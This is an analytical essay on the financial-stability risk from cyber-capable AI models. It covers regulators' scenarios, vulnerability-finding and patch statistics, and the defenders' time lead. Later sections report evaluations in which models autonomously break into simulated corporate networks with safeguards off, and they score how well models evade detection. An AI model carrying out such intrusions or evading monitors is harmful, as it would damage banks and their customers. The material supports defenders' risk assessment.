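Ranking also works only if minor flaws can wait. If a model can combine three minor flaws into a serious attack, a bank that has sensibly postponed fixing all three may be vulnerable to it. According to the ESRB, a bank that patches quickly risks breaking something, while one that tests thoroughly stays exposed for longer.

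The time available for that choice is shrinking, because attackers can work backwards from a patch to an exploit. The ESRB cites reports that current models have cut this work from weeks to well under a day, and warns of "unpatchable time windows", in which a bank would have to repair a critical system faster than attackers can exploit the flaw. Banks that cut their testing to keep up would probably cause more outages. The ESRB cites the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024 as an example of how far a failure in shared technology can spread.

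Banks also share much of their software, cloud computing and security products, so one flaw could let attackers into many of them at about the same time. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires most financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that these registers may miss the suppliers' own suppliers and open-source components deep inside a product. The ESRB worries most about payment, clearing and settlement systems, which complete transactions between institutions. Banks can't easily replace a settlement system that goes offline, whereas customers can move to another bank if theirs does.

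The last step of the argument is that repeated technical disruption could cause financial trouble by convincing customers that their bank is unsafe, even if they have lost no money. They might then move their deposits elsewhere. This is probably the most speculative step. In the foreword to the *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026), ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić described euro area banks as strongly positioned to absorb shocks, with ample liquidity and capital. Those reserves would help a bank survive a wave of withdrawals, though they wouldn't restart its payment system.

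### Three scenarios without odds

The ESRB illustrates its argument with three hypothetical scenarios, which are meant for discussing how damage might spread. It does not estimate how likely they are.

In the mildest scenario, criminals use AI to attack smaller banks, other financial firms and cryptocurrency companies. Models of doubtful origin appear on the dark web, and it is unclear whether they are the advanced ones. Several cryptocurrency firms suffer catastrophic losses, and authorities have to wind up or restructure one bank. The wider financial system keeps working, but customers of small banks move their money to larger ones, and rating agencies later downgrade the small banks.

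In another scenario, a few powerful states keep the best models to themselves, and within three months their intelligence services have hidden access to the systems of most large EU banks and financial authorities. The banks notice odd behaviour and dismiss most of it as noise. Nothing stops working, but foreign competitors gradually gain from years of stolen plans and negotiating positions.

In the most severe scenario, a hostile state obtains a fully working model and uses it to break into payment, clearing and settlement systems. The state then disrupts them all at once, spreads false information to increase the panic, and leaks the model so that criminals and activists can join in. These actions severely damage the EU financial sector.

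European institutions lack approved or comparable models in all three scenarios, so the scenarios illustrate the danger of AI attackers and of unequal access. None describes a bank harmed by receiving a model. The spying scenario is awkward for supporters of wider *government* access, however, because its attackers are intelligence services that got their models through official contracts. A government that uses a model to defend its own banks can also use it to spy on another country's.

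### The ECB's evidence

In *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn, 2026), also part of the ECB's November review, Jonas Wendelborn, Sándor Gardó, Benjamin Klaus and Guido Pistorius reach much the same conclusion as the ESRB, but with newer data. As EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) summarises it, cheap AI agents make attacks easier to launch, while defenders have to pay for the most advanced models, obey rules on their use and make decisions more slowly because of regulation. Wendelborn and his colleagues expect this to put defenders at a disadvantage, at least in the near term. They warn that even banks with strong security remain exposed, because access is unequal and banks rely on a few outside providers.

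The analysis uses attack records from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents retrieved on 10 November, AI model test results extracted the next day, and comparisons of the models' costs. The repository covers publicly reported attacks that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure. It broadened its inclusion rules on 1 February 2023, which may explain part of the rise in recorded attacks since then. Late reports affect the figures for recent months. The repository also omits many ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment.

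The lack of ransomware in these records is probably their most serious limitation, because criminals after money are among the attackers cheap models should help most. The records can't establish that AI has made attacks on banks more common. The paper's argument depends more on the costs and test results, including the finding that Chinese models had caught up with Mythos on simpler tests within four months.

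A case of the kind they fear has also been reported. According to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), CrowdStrike found that someone in China had probably used a Chinese AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. Claude Code is a programming tool on general sale, so keeping banks out of Glasswing would not have prevented this.

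### Risk from attackers and risk from access

People discussing these warnings often conflate two claims. The first is that attackers with AI make the financial system less safe. The second is that giving models to governments, large banks and other established institutions adds a danger of its own. Most of the ESRB's report supports the first claim, which would be just as true if AI developers refused access to every bank.

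Critics might blame a bank's access to a cyber-capable model for a rise in risk that attackers' models caused, as an invented example shows. Suppose a bank had a 2% chance of serious disruption each year, which rises to 6% once attackers have such models. If the bank gets a model too, its risk from attacks falls to 3%, but hurried patches and reliance on the AI supplier add 1 percentage point. The total of 4% is twice the original risk, but the bank can't return to 2%. It should take the model because its risk would be 6% without it.

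The dangers that the ESRB describes divide roughly as follows.

| Danger | Without access for banks | What access could add |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper, faster attacks | Present | More attackers, if a model or account leaks |
| Too many flaws to assess | Present, as software makers and researchers report more | Flaws that banks find in their own systems |
| Outages from hurried patching | Present | More patches to install, if banks find more flaws |
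| Flaws in shared software | Present | Little |
| Dependence on a few AI suppliers | Present where banks already use AI | Dependence for security as well |
| Unequal protection | Present between countries | A wider gap, if only some banks get in |

Overload is the hardest to classify. Attackers usually keep quiet about the flaws they find, so a bank's list of flaws to fix grows mainly when defenders find and report them. In that sense, access does cause overload. But many of the reports concern other companies' products, and a bank has to install the patches for those whether or not it has a model. Excluding the bank from an access programme would spare it only the reports of flaws in its own systems, and attackers could still find those flaws.

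The ESRB offers little support for concerns about leaks from approved members. Attackers obtain models in its mildest and most severe scenarios, but it attributes neither case to a bank or any other approved user. It gives more attention to banks' dependence on AI providers. It lists AI models among the services that banks buy from a limited number of providers, and warns that foreign governments could make those providers restrict their best features. It also notes that banks struggle to track where they use AI, which could make an incident harder to manage. Bank supervisors seem to share this concern. Anand and colleagues report that American regulators have been asking banks whether they use AI agents in cyber defence and can control increasingly autonomous systems.

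A stronger argument against access is that many banks could fail together. Suppose there are 100 banks like the one in the example. Without models, each has a 6% risk of serious disruption a year, so about six are disrupted in a typical year, usually at different times. With models from the same supplier, each bank's risk from attacks falls to 3%, but there is also a 1% chance each year that the supplier fails and disrupts all 100 on the same day. The average number of disrupted banks falls from six to four a year, but a central banker might reasonably refuse the change because of the risk to the whole sector, even though a bank's own security chief would welcome it.

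This argument assumes that the banks without models would fail independently, but the ESRB's own discussion of shared software gives reason to doubt that. An attacker who knows of a flaw in a product that all 100 banks use could also disrupt them at once. If defensive use of the models lowers the annual probability of such an attack by more than one percentage point, wider access reduces the risk to the whole sector as well as to each bank.

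None of these authorities concludes that banks should be denied advanced models. In its July warning, the ESRB called on the EU to build up its own capacity, expertise and strategic autonomy. Aldasoro and colleagues want defenders to get the models before attackers do. They reason that firms left to themselves will probably do too little to find flaws in shared code, because the firm that finds a flaw pays for the search while everyone else gets much of the benefit. The authorities mostly object to access that is unequal or that someone else can withdraw. Adding a few more large banks to a programme, all dependent on the same American supplier, would solve neither problem.

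### A dispute about the transition

The ESRB expects attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term. In the long run, it expects defenders to gain more than attackers, as it says they did in earlier technological shifts, but it doesn't say when this will happen and offers little argument beyond that precedent. Much of its disagreement with the AI companies is therefore about the next few years.

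OpenAI calls this period a brief window in which defenders are ahead, while the ESRB thinks attackers are ahead. Both could be right, because OpenAI is looking at who gets the best models first and the ESRB at who can act on them first. A bank that gets a model six months before a criminal gang, but needs eight months to repair the flaws it finds, would still be exposed for two months.

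## Whether discovered flaws get fixed

A third view is that access to models matters less than the capacity to repair flaws, because software makers and banks already know of more flaws than they can fix. A bank that takes eight months to fix the flaws a model finds can become safer by getting the model sooner or by fixing flaws faster, but most of the debate in 2026 has been about getting models sooner.

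In May, when euro area banks did not have access to Mythos, Frank Elderson of the ECB said that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," according to Reuters' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). He also said that the security issues supervisors had been raising with banks for years were all still valid but needed faster action, according to The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws*.

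Banks still have old weaknesses to fix that they learned about without Mythos. In 2024 the ECB tested how 109 banks would cope with a severe cyberattack. *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* (Elderson, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the banks had dealt with almost three-quarters of the resulting findings, which left more than a quarter open about two years after the test. Because the test looked at how banks respond and recover, many of the open findings probably need slow organisational changes rather than patches.

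### What the published counts measure

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which reported in an update on 22 May that about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic gave no total for how many the partners had fixed. The figure leaves out less serious bugs, which can far outnumber the serious ones. For example, Cloudflare, a partner that runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were high or critical.

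Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself, and the most discouraging figures come from this separate effort. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, compared Anthropic's totals with its public ledger of findings. He reported in September that only 10.5% of 26,153 findings had reached the ledger, which listed 202 of them, or 0.8% of the total, as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes at the time, or 1.6%, and Garrity couldn't reconcile the two counts.

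These percentages do not apply to the partners' 10,000 flaws. Garrity calculated them as shares of all the candidates that Anthropic's models had produced in open-source code, whatever their severity. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability, before anyone has checked it.

By 2 November, the total on Anthropic's (2026) dashboard had reached 37,966 candidate flaws. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them to 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 629, which is 1.7% of the candidates but 12% of those reported. Maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about, so the 12% is the fairer measure of their work.

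In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to its reports being early in the 90-day disclosure window. That explanation has become weaker. Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,596 reports by then, according to Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, they would cover only 39% of them after more than five months. The share of real flaws fixed may be a little higher, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it and some of the early reports were probably wrong.

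Firefox has done much better. Its maker, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview. In November OpenAI announced that GPT‑6 Cyber had found another 81, all of high severity, and had shown that 30 known flaws were worse than people thought, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). OpenAI suggested fixes, and Mozilla has begun distributing updates, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported, though Mozilla may not have fixed all 81. The 271 earlier repairs didn't leave the browser free of serious flaws, although some of the 81 may be in code that Mozilla wrote after the spring.

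Much less information is available about banks, which have good reason not to publish a list of their weaknesses. Reuters reported in May that large American banks with access to Mythos were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses in their systems.

| Who searched, and when | What the count includes | Found | Known to be fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners, by May | High and critical flaws in their own software | Over 10,000 | No total given |
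| Anthropic, by September | All candidates in open-source code | 26,153 | 202 (ledger) or 421 (dashboard) |
| Anthropic, by 2 November | All candidates in open-source code | 37,966 | 629 |
| Mozilla, spring | Flaws fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 |
| OpenAI, by November | Previously unknown, high-severity Firefox flaws | 81 | Updates under way |
| Large US banks, by May | Weaknesses in their own systems | "Scores" | No total given |

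### How many of the flaws are serious

Garrity also compared how Claude (Anthropic's family of models, which includes Mythos) and the software's maintainers rated the severity of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

The sample was full of flaws Claude considered serious because Anthropic prioritises the worst-looking ones when it reports them. Among all the candidates Anthropic had in May, Claude had rated only 27% high or critical. Human review is a better test of those ratings. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the findings Claude rated high or critical and agreed that 62.4% belonged in that range. Most of the others were real but less serious. Maintainers may give lower ratings than the security firms because they know how people use their software, though they may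 also prefer to play down flaws in their own work.

Anthropic didn't say who rated the partners' 10,000 flaws. If the model did, and its ratings held up equally often, the true number would be nearer 6,000, which is still a lot of work.

A real flaw may also not be worth fixing. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they had reviewed by November, but Anthropic includes in that figure duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. Garrity cites the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl. Of Mythos's five findings in curl, three were false, one was a harmless bug and one was a vulnerability.

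The low repair rate is less alarming if few of these flaws are dangerous in practice, and so far few seem to be. Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, reviewed 481 kernel flaws published in July and judged that none generally needed an emergency patch, though a few were urgent for particular users, such as those running untrusted virtual machines on certain AMD processors. For the first half of 2026, Garrity identified 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI's help, and CyberScoop reported that attackers were no more or less likely to exploit these than others disclosed in the same period.

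However, ratings of individual flaws may understate the danger when a model can combine several flaws. Attackers may also turn to flaws they ignored in the first half of the year once better models make those flaws easier to exploit.

### What has to happen before a flaw is gone

A hypothetical example shows which steps in fixing a flaw take time. Suppose a shared software library reads the customer's reference from each payment message. It sets aside memory for 64 characters but never checks the reference's length, so a longer one overwrites adjacent memory. A model finds the flaw and writes a report.

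Someone has to validate each reported flaw by reproducing it, establishing whether an outsider could trigger it and checking that nobody has already reported it. Anthropic pays six security firms to do this for open-source code, and by November they had reviewed about a sixth of its candidate flaws. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 after this review. Duplicates account for part of the difference, and Anthropic says it also hasn't had the capacity to report many confirmed bugs. It had sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without outside review.

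The patch might be a single line that rejects any reference longer than 64 characters. But the maintainer also has to look for the same mistake elsewhere, make sure the change doesn't break anything and perhaps repair older versions that people still use. Anthropic estimated in May that a high- or critical-severity bug found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

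Once the patch is public, an attacker who compares the two versions can see the new line and know to send 65 characters or more. With open-source software, the change may appear in the public code before most users have a finished update to install. Published descriptions also help attackers. One entry on Anthropic's dashboard, for a flaw in the web server nginx, gives the faulty function, the line number and the kind of request that triggers the fault. Anthropic generally waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing such details, but attackers can study the patch itself in the meantime.

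The bank therefore has reason to hurry, but the same line of code could stop its payments. Suppose one of its older systems has always padded references with spaces to 70 characters. Nobody noticed because the extra spaces happened to land in unused memory. After the update, the library refuses every message from that system. A day of testing on a copy of the payment system would probably reveal the problem. Without that test, the bank would cause the outage it feared from an attacker. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 also began with a faulty update.

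A bank may have to wait for a supplier before it has a fix to test. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices, that could have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed it, but each device maker has to build the new version into its own product and get customers to install it. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, so some of the 629 flaws it counts as patched are probably still present on many machines.

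Installation also has to follow the bank's own rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to record, test, approve and verify changes to their systems, and a bank may avoid changes during busy periods such as the end of the year. A very old system may have no patch because its supplier has closed or no longer supports that version. The bank might then block references longer than 64 characters before they reach the system, or disconnect the system from networks that outsiders can use. Banks can do this kind of protective work without a cyber-capable model, and it is much of what Elderson was asking for.

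Organisations have more fixes to install. Brinqa, which sells vulnerability-management software, counted 167 fixes in April's Patch Tuesday, Microsoft's monthly security release, and 966 in September's. A bank installs them in bundles rather than one by one, but larger bundles change more code and need more testing. Over the same six releases, the number of flaws that attackers were already exploiting at release stayed between zero and two. That count excludes attacks on those who installed the patches late, which are the concern for a bank that is slow to patch.

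### The arithmetic of a backlog

A simple invented example shows how long repairs could take. If an organisation has B known flaws, finds f more each month and repairs r, its backlog after t months is

B + (f − r) × t

Suppose it starts with 10,000 flaws and repairs 500 a month.

| New flaws found per month | Backlog after a year | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 20 months |
| 300 | 7,600 | 50 months |
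| 500 | 10,000 | Never |
| 700 | 12,400 | Never |

Clearing the backlog takes 20 months even if the organisation finds no new flaws. The backlog grows whenever the organisation finds flaws faster than it repairs them, and a better model for finding flaws adds to it.

Unreported flaws exist whether or not anyone lists them, and listing them lets the organisation choose what to repair first, so a longer list isn't necessarily more dangerous. If 1,000 of the 10,000 flaws are dangerous and the organisation can tell which, it can fix them in two months. If its ratings mark 2,000 as dangerous and only half of those are, fixing the dangerous ones could take up to four months. Inflated severity ratings therefore delay the most important repairs, which makes the disagreement between Claude and the maintainers a practical problem.

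Anthropic's open-source figures are less encouraging than the invented ones. Between the dashboard totals Garrity used in September and those of 2 November, Anthropic's models added about 11,800 candidates, or more than 5,000 a month. Known patches rose by 208, or roughly 90 a month. At that pace, maintainers would need about four years to patch the flaws already reported to them. In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years just to send its existing candidates to maintainers. Its net rate of reporting has since fallen from about 27 a day to about 21, although Anthropic lowered the November total by removing duplicates.

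Projections like these assume that repair capacity stays the same, but in the Linux kernel it hasn't. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, has published counts of the catalogued flaws fixed in each release. According to *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*, the number averaged around 500 for versions 6.9 to 6.19, has exceeded 1,000 since version 7.0 and passed 1,500 in version 7.2. TechSpot notes that most of these flaws are low-priority or affect obsolete parts of the kernel, and that maintainers have responded partly by deleting old drivers. Deleting unneeded code is an efficient repair because it also removes undiscovered flaws.

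Linux has many paid developers, though, and a project with two volunteers can't triple its output because a model has started sending it reports.

### Can models do the repairs?

Models can already write many of the patches. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, systems from seven teams had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in real open-source programs. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11.

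The contest was a good test of whether a patch works, because a successful patch had to stop the attack and leave the program able to pass its normal tests. It was a weaker test of whether a maintainer would want the patch, because a patch can pass every test and still be clumsy code that someone has to maintain for years.

Automated patching has since grown in scale. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes an automated system that validated and generated patches for 948 Linux kernel flaws in one run. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a machine gain more control over it. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, or about $1,270 per flaw, which is cheap compared with the weeks of expert work each might otherwise take. OpenAI reports that maintainers are moving quickly, but InternetUA reported that OpenAI had passed them 304 critical findings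 with proposed fixes, far fewer than the 948 patches. So even where patches are cheap and maintainers are unusually capable, producing patches seems to be faster than getting them to maintainers for approval.

Anthropic has tried to save time by removing its own human review. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced a free service called OSS Scanner on 8 October. It regularly searches the code of projects that sign up and sends the model's reports straight to them, with a proposed fix where the model has one. Anthropic trusts the reports more because models have improved quickly. On one academic test, they found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

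The early results are good. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that professional testers examined 97 findings of high or critical severity from 48 projects, and 85 met Anthropic's usual standard for disclosure. Another 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and only one was invalid. Pogorelec quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation as saying that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better, particularly when they came with a working exploit.

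OSS Scanner moves much of the checking from Anthropic to the maintainers, as KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026) objected. Whether that helps depends on how much time the maintainers have. Anthropic seems to agree, since its *OSS Scanner* page describes the service as meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The service also lets projects pause the reports, and unchecked findings don't start the usual 90-day disclosure deadline. These are sensible protections for volunteers, but they mean the service does least for the overloaded projects where unfixed flaws are most likely to pile up.

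OpenAI has taken the opposite approach for some projects. Under a scheme described in its *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers review the model's findings before maintainers see them and help write the patches. The security firm Trail of Bits is a partner. The scheme spares maintainers more work than OSS Scanner does, but it can grow only as fast as the supply of engineers.

The Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain hundreds of widely used programs, found a way to reduce the checking for everyone. Before scanning, 75 of its project committees wrote down which parts of their software mattered, whom it was supposed to trust and which risks they had already accepted. The foundation used Mythos 5 to scan 230 repositories (separate collections of code) over three days in August. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that few findings were false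 and that each finding came with a separately reviewed draft patch. The written guidance also cut the cost of a scan by about a fifth.

The Apache foundation ranked the reports by how the software is used, so that volunteers wouldn't spend time on severe flaws in code that nobody reaches. Each project still decides what to fix and when, and the foundation hasn't said how many flaws its projects have repaired. Even so, Apache needed Glasswing access to do any of this. Access and repair capacity can be hard to separate for an organisation that maintains its own code.

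### What OSS-Fuzz achieved

Open-source maintainers have dealt with large numbers of machine-generated reports before. In 2016 Google started OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously runs open-source programs on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs to find ones that make them crash. By May 2025, Google counted more than 13,000 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix across about 1,000 projects. Anthropic modelled OSS Scanner's entry criteria on OSS-Fuzz.

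That is an average of about 130 a month over eight and a half years, compared with roughly 90 a month for Anthropic's findings this autumn. Maintainers are therefore fixing the flaws Anthropic reports at a fairly normal pace. The difference is that Anthropic's models produce candidate flaws much faster than anyone can check or fix them.

OSS-Fuzz succeeds partly because maintainers have little to check. Each report includes the input that caused the crash, so a maintainer can run it and see the fault. When the maintainer changes the code, the service runs the input again and closes the report if the crash has gone. AI developers can copy this approach for flaws that cause crashes, and a working exploit serves much the same purpose as a crash-causing input.

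Confirming a flaw is harder when the fault is one of logic. If a program lets the wrong person log in, nothing crashes, and whether the behaviour is a flaw depends on who was supposed to have access. Language models are valuable partly because they can find such faults and OSS-Fuzz can't. Apache's written guidance helps the model because it describes what the program is meant to allow, but somebody who knows the program has to write it. The OSS-Fuzz record is therefore better evidence that maintainers can keep up with memory errors than that they can keep up with everything a model may find.

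### Who can use what they find

The view that repair matters more than access applies well to shared open-source software. Anthropic alone has reported thousands of flaws that maintainers have not yet patched, so paying a maintainer would probably do more good than spending the same money on access for another bank.

The view fits less well where the institution that finds a flaw can also fix it. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 2,100 may include many minor flaws. But Anthropic convincingly explains that businesses were repairing their own code, while most open-source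 repairs had to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. These customers also didn't need a place in Glasswing, because Claude Opus 4.7 was available to the public.

Mythos could help a bank repair the payment programs that its own staff maintain, if they have time to test the changes. Before pressing for a bank to get access, a supervisor could ask how long the bank took to install its last critical patch and how many weaknesses from 2024 it still hasn't fixed.

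## How long defenders keep their lead over attackers

A bank benefits from early access to a cyber-capable model only if it installs its patches before attackers get an equally good model. The defenders' lead is the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting an equivalent one. Estimates of this lead for 2026 range from about three months to seven or more, largely because they are based on different tasks. Whether even seven months is enough depends on how quickly organisations install patches.

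### What a few months are worth

Suppose a patch for a flaw exists, and every h months half of the systems that still lack it install it. Half remain unpatched after h months, a quarter after 2h, and a share of 2^(−W/h) after W months. If attackers become able to use the flaw at that point, the share of systems already protected is

1 − 2^(−W/h)

In this invented example, a four-month lead protects 75% of systems if h is 2, but only about 21% if h is 12.

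Defenders usually use up part of their lead before there is a patch to install. If finding the flaw and producing the patch takes three months, a four-month lead leaves one month for installation and a seven-month lead leaves four.

| Time left once the patch exists | h = 2 months | h = 6 months | h = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 29% | 11% | 6% |
| 4 months | 75% | 37% | 21% |
| 7 months | 91% | 55% | 33% |

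Only the ratio of the time left (W) to the installation time (h) matters, so halving h helps as much as doubling W. Banks have some control over h but can't control when a Chinese developer releases its next model.

Real values of h vary widely. For a browser that updates itself, h might be a week, so 94% of users would be protected after four weeks. Banks closed almost three-quarters of the findings from the ECB's 2024 test in about two years, which roughly fits an h of 12 months, though much of that work probably wasn't patching.

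The formula overstates defenders' lead for some flaws, because it assumes that attackers can't use a flaw until they have a model as good as the one that found it. A weaker model may be enough to work out the flaw from a public patch. Early access still lets defenders write the fix before attackers know about the flaw, but if attackers can do this, organisations that install the fix late get very little protection from the lead.

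### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Much of the public evidence on attack capability comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into by itself. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in March that, over eighteen months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress on one realistic simulation to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt, though none had finished it (cited in Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

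The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and also completed an industrial control simulation that no earlier model had passed.

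The Last Ones has weak defences and a way in that AISI planted. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research and has stronger security controls and no planted way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). On 1 December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had broken in during every completed run, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026).

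| Range | Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT‑5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT‑5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT‑6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT‑6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

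GPT‑6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some reporters compared that time with the five months AISI had spent, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that AISI spent those months building the test, not trying to pass it.

AISI had expected the range to last much longer. It was also struck that the Astra models got in by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. GPT‑5.6 Sol came out in July and GPT‑6 Astra in September, so OpenAI's models went from failing every attempt to succeeding every time in about two months. AISI adds that GPT‑5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, in which case the jump was smaller than it looks.

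The costs are far below the $5,000 to $10,000 that Aldasoro and colleagues estimated for a full attack using Mythos Preview. The two figures come from different methods, so the difference doesn't measure how far prices have fallen.

### What a test without defenders leaves out

AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what a paying customer could do with the public version. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. Gaining that foothold can be much of the work of an attack, and AISI plans to test it separately from what follows.

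Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. An attacker therefore has fewer ways in, but less to search through.

The range had automated controls, but its most important omission was a security team to watch for intruders and try to remove them. AISI therefore can't tell from these runs whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do lasting damage on a live network. The NCSC found in March that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

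*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that the model scored 100% on individual challenges in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT‑5.6 Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85%. On evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51%. If that holds outside the laboratory, the model generation that made the difference on Zero Energy barely improved at avoiding detection, which is probably the most encouraging result in this debate for a bank with a good monitoring team.

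Irregular also saw no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. AISI, however, thinks its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical", the top level of OpenAI's cybersecurity risk scale. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. The two evaluators probably mean different things by "hardened". A well-designed network for a fictional company may still be easier to enter than the best-protected real systems.

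A security team may not notice an intruder, though. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports on exercises in which testers from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, broke into two organisations that run essential services and gained broad control of both networks. Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are far too few to generalise from, but a test with no active defenders may be fairly realistic for some companies.

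### How far behind open-weight models are

Developers can't monitor or withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The gap between such models and the best closed ones is therefore a useful guide to defenders' lead over ordinary criminals, but not to their lead over intelligence services with private models.

In July AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program, and on longer simulated attacks. GLM‑5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from February. On The Last Ones, one of the simulated attacks, it got only as far as Claude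 Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

Some open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI calculated that one long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM‑5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4‑Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if DeepSeek has some chance of finishing, and it got less far than models that were well behind the frontier.

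The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the model, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe. In a test on 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 component, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. But it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

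Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished one attempt in ten, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish, so the lead was about three months if measured by the time between the two models' first successes. But Kimi K3 succeeded less often than the first version of Mythos Preview had, so the lead is longer if measured by reliability.

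The ECB found that Chinese models matched Mythos on simpler tests within four months, but it added that only the most advanced models could pass harder tests, according to EconoTimes. The ECB collected its test data seven months after Mythos appeared. If those most advanced models included no Chinese ones, the lead on harder tests had already lasted seven months. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

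| Comparison | Apparent lead |
|---|---|
| First completion of The Last Ones, Mythos Preview to Kimi K3 | About 3 months |
| AISI's short tasks, GLM‑5.2 | 4 months |
| ECB, simpler tests, Chinese models | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October, open-weight models | 6 to 7 months |
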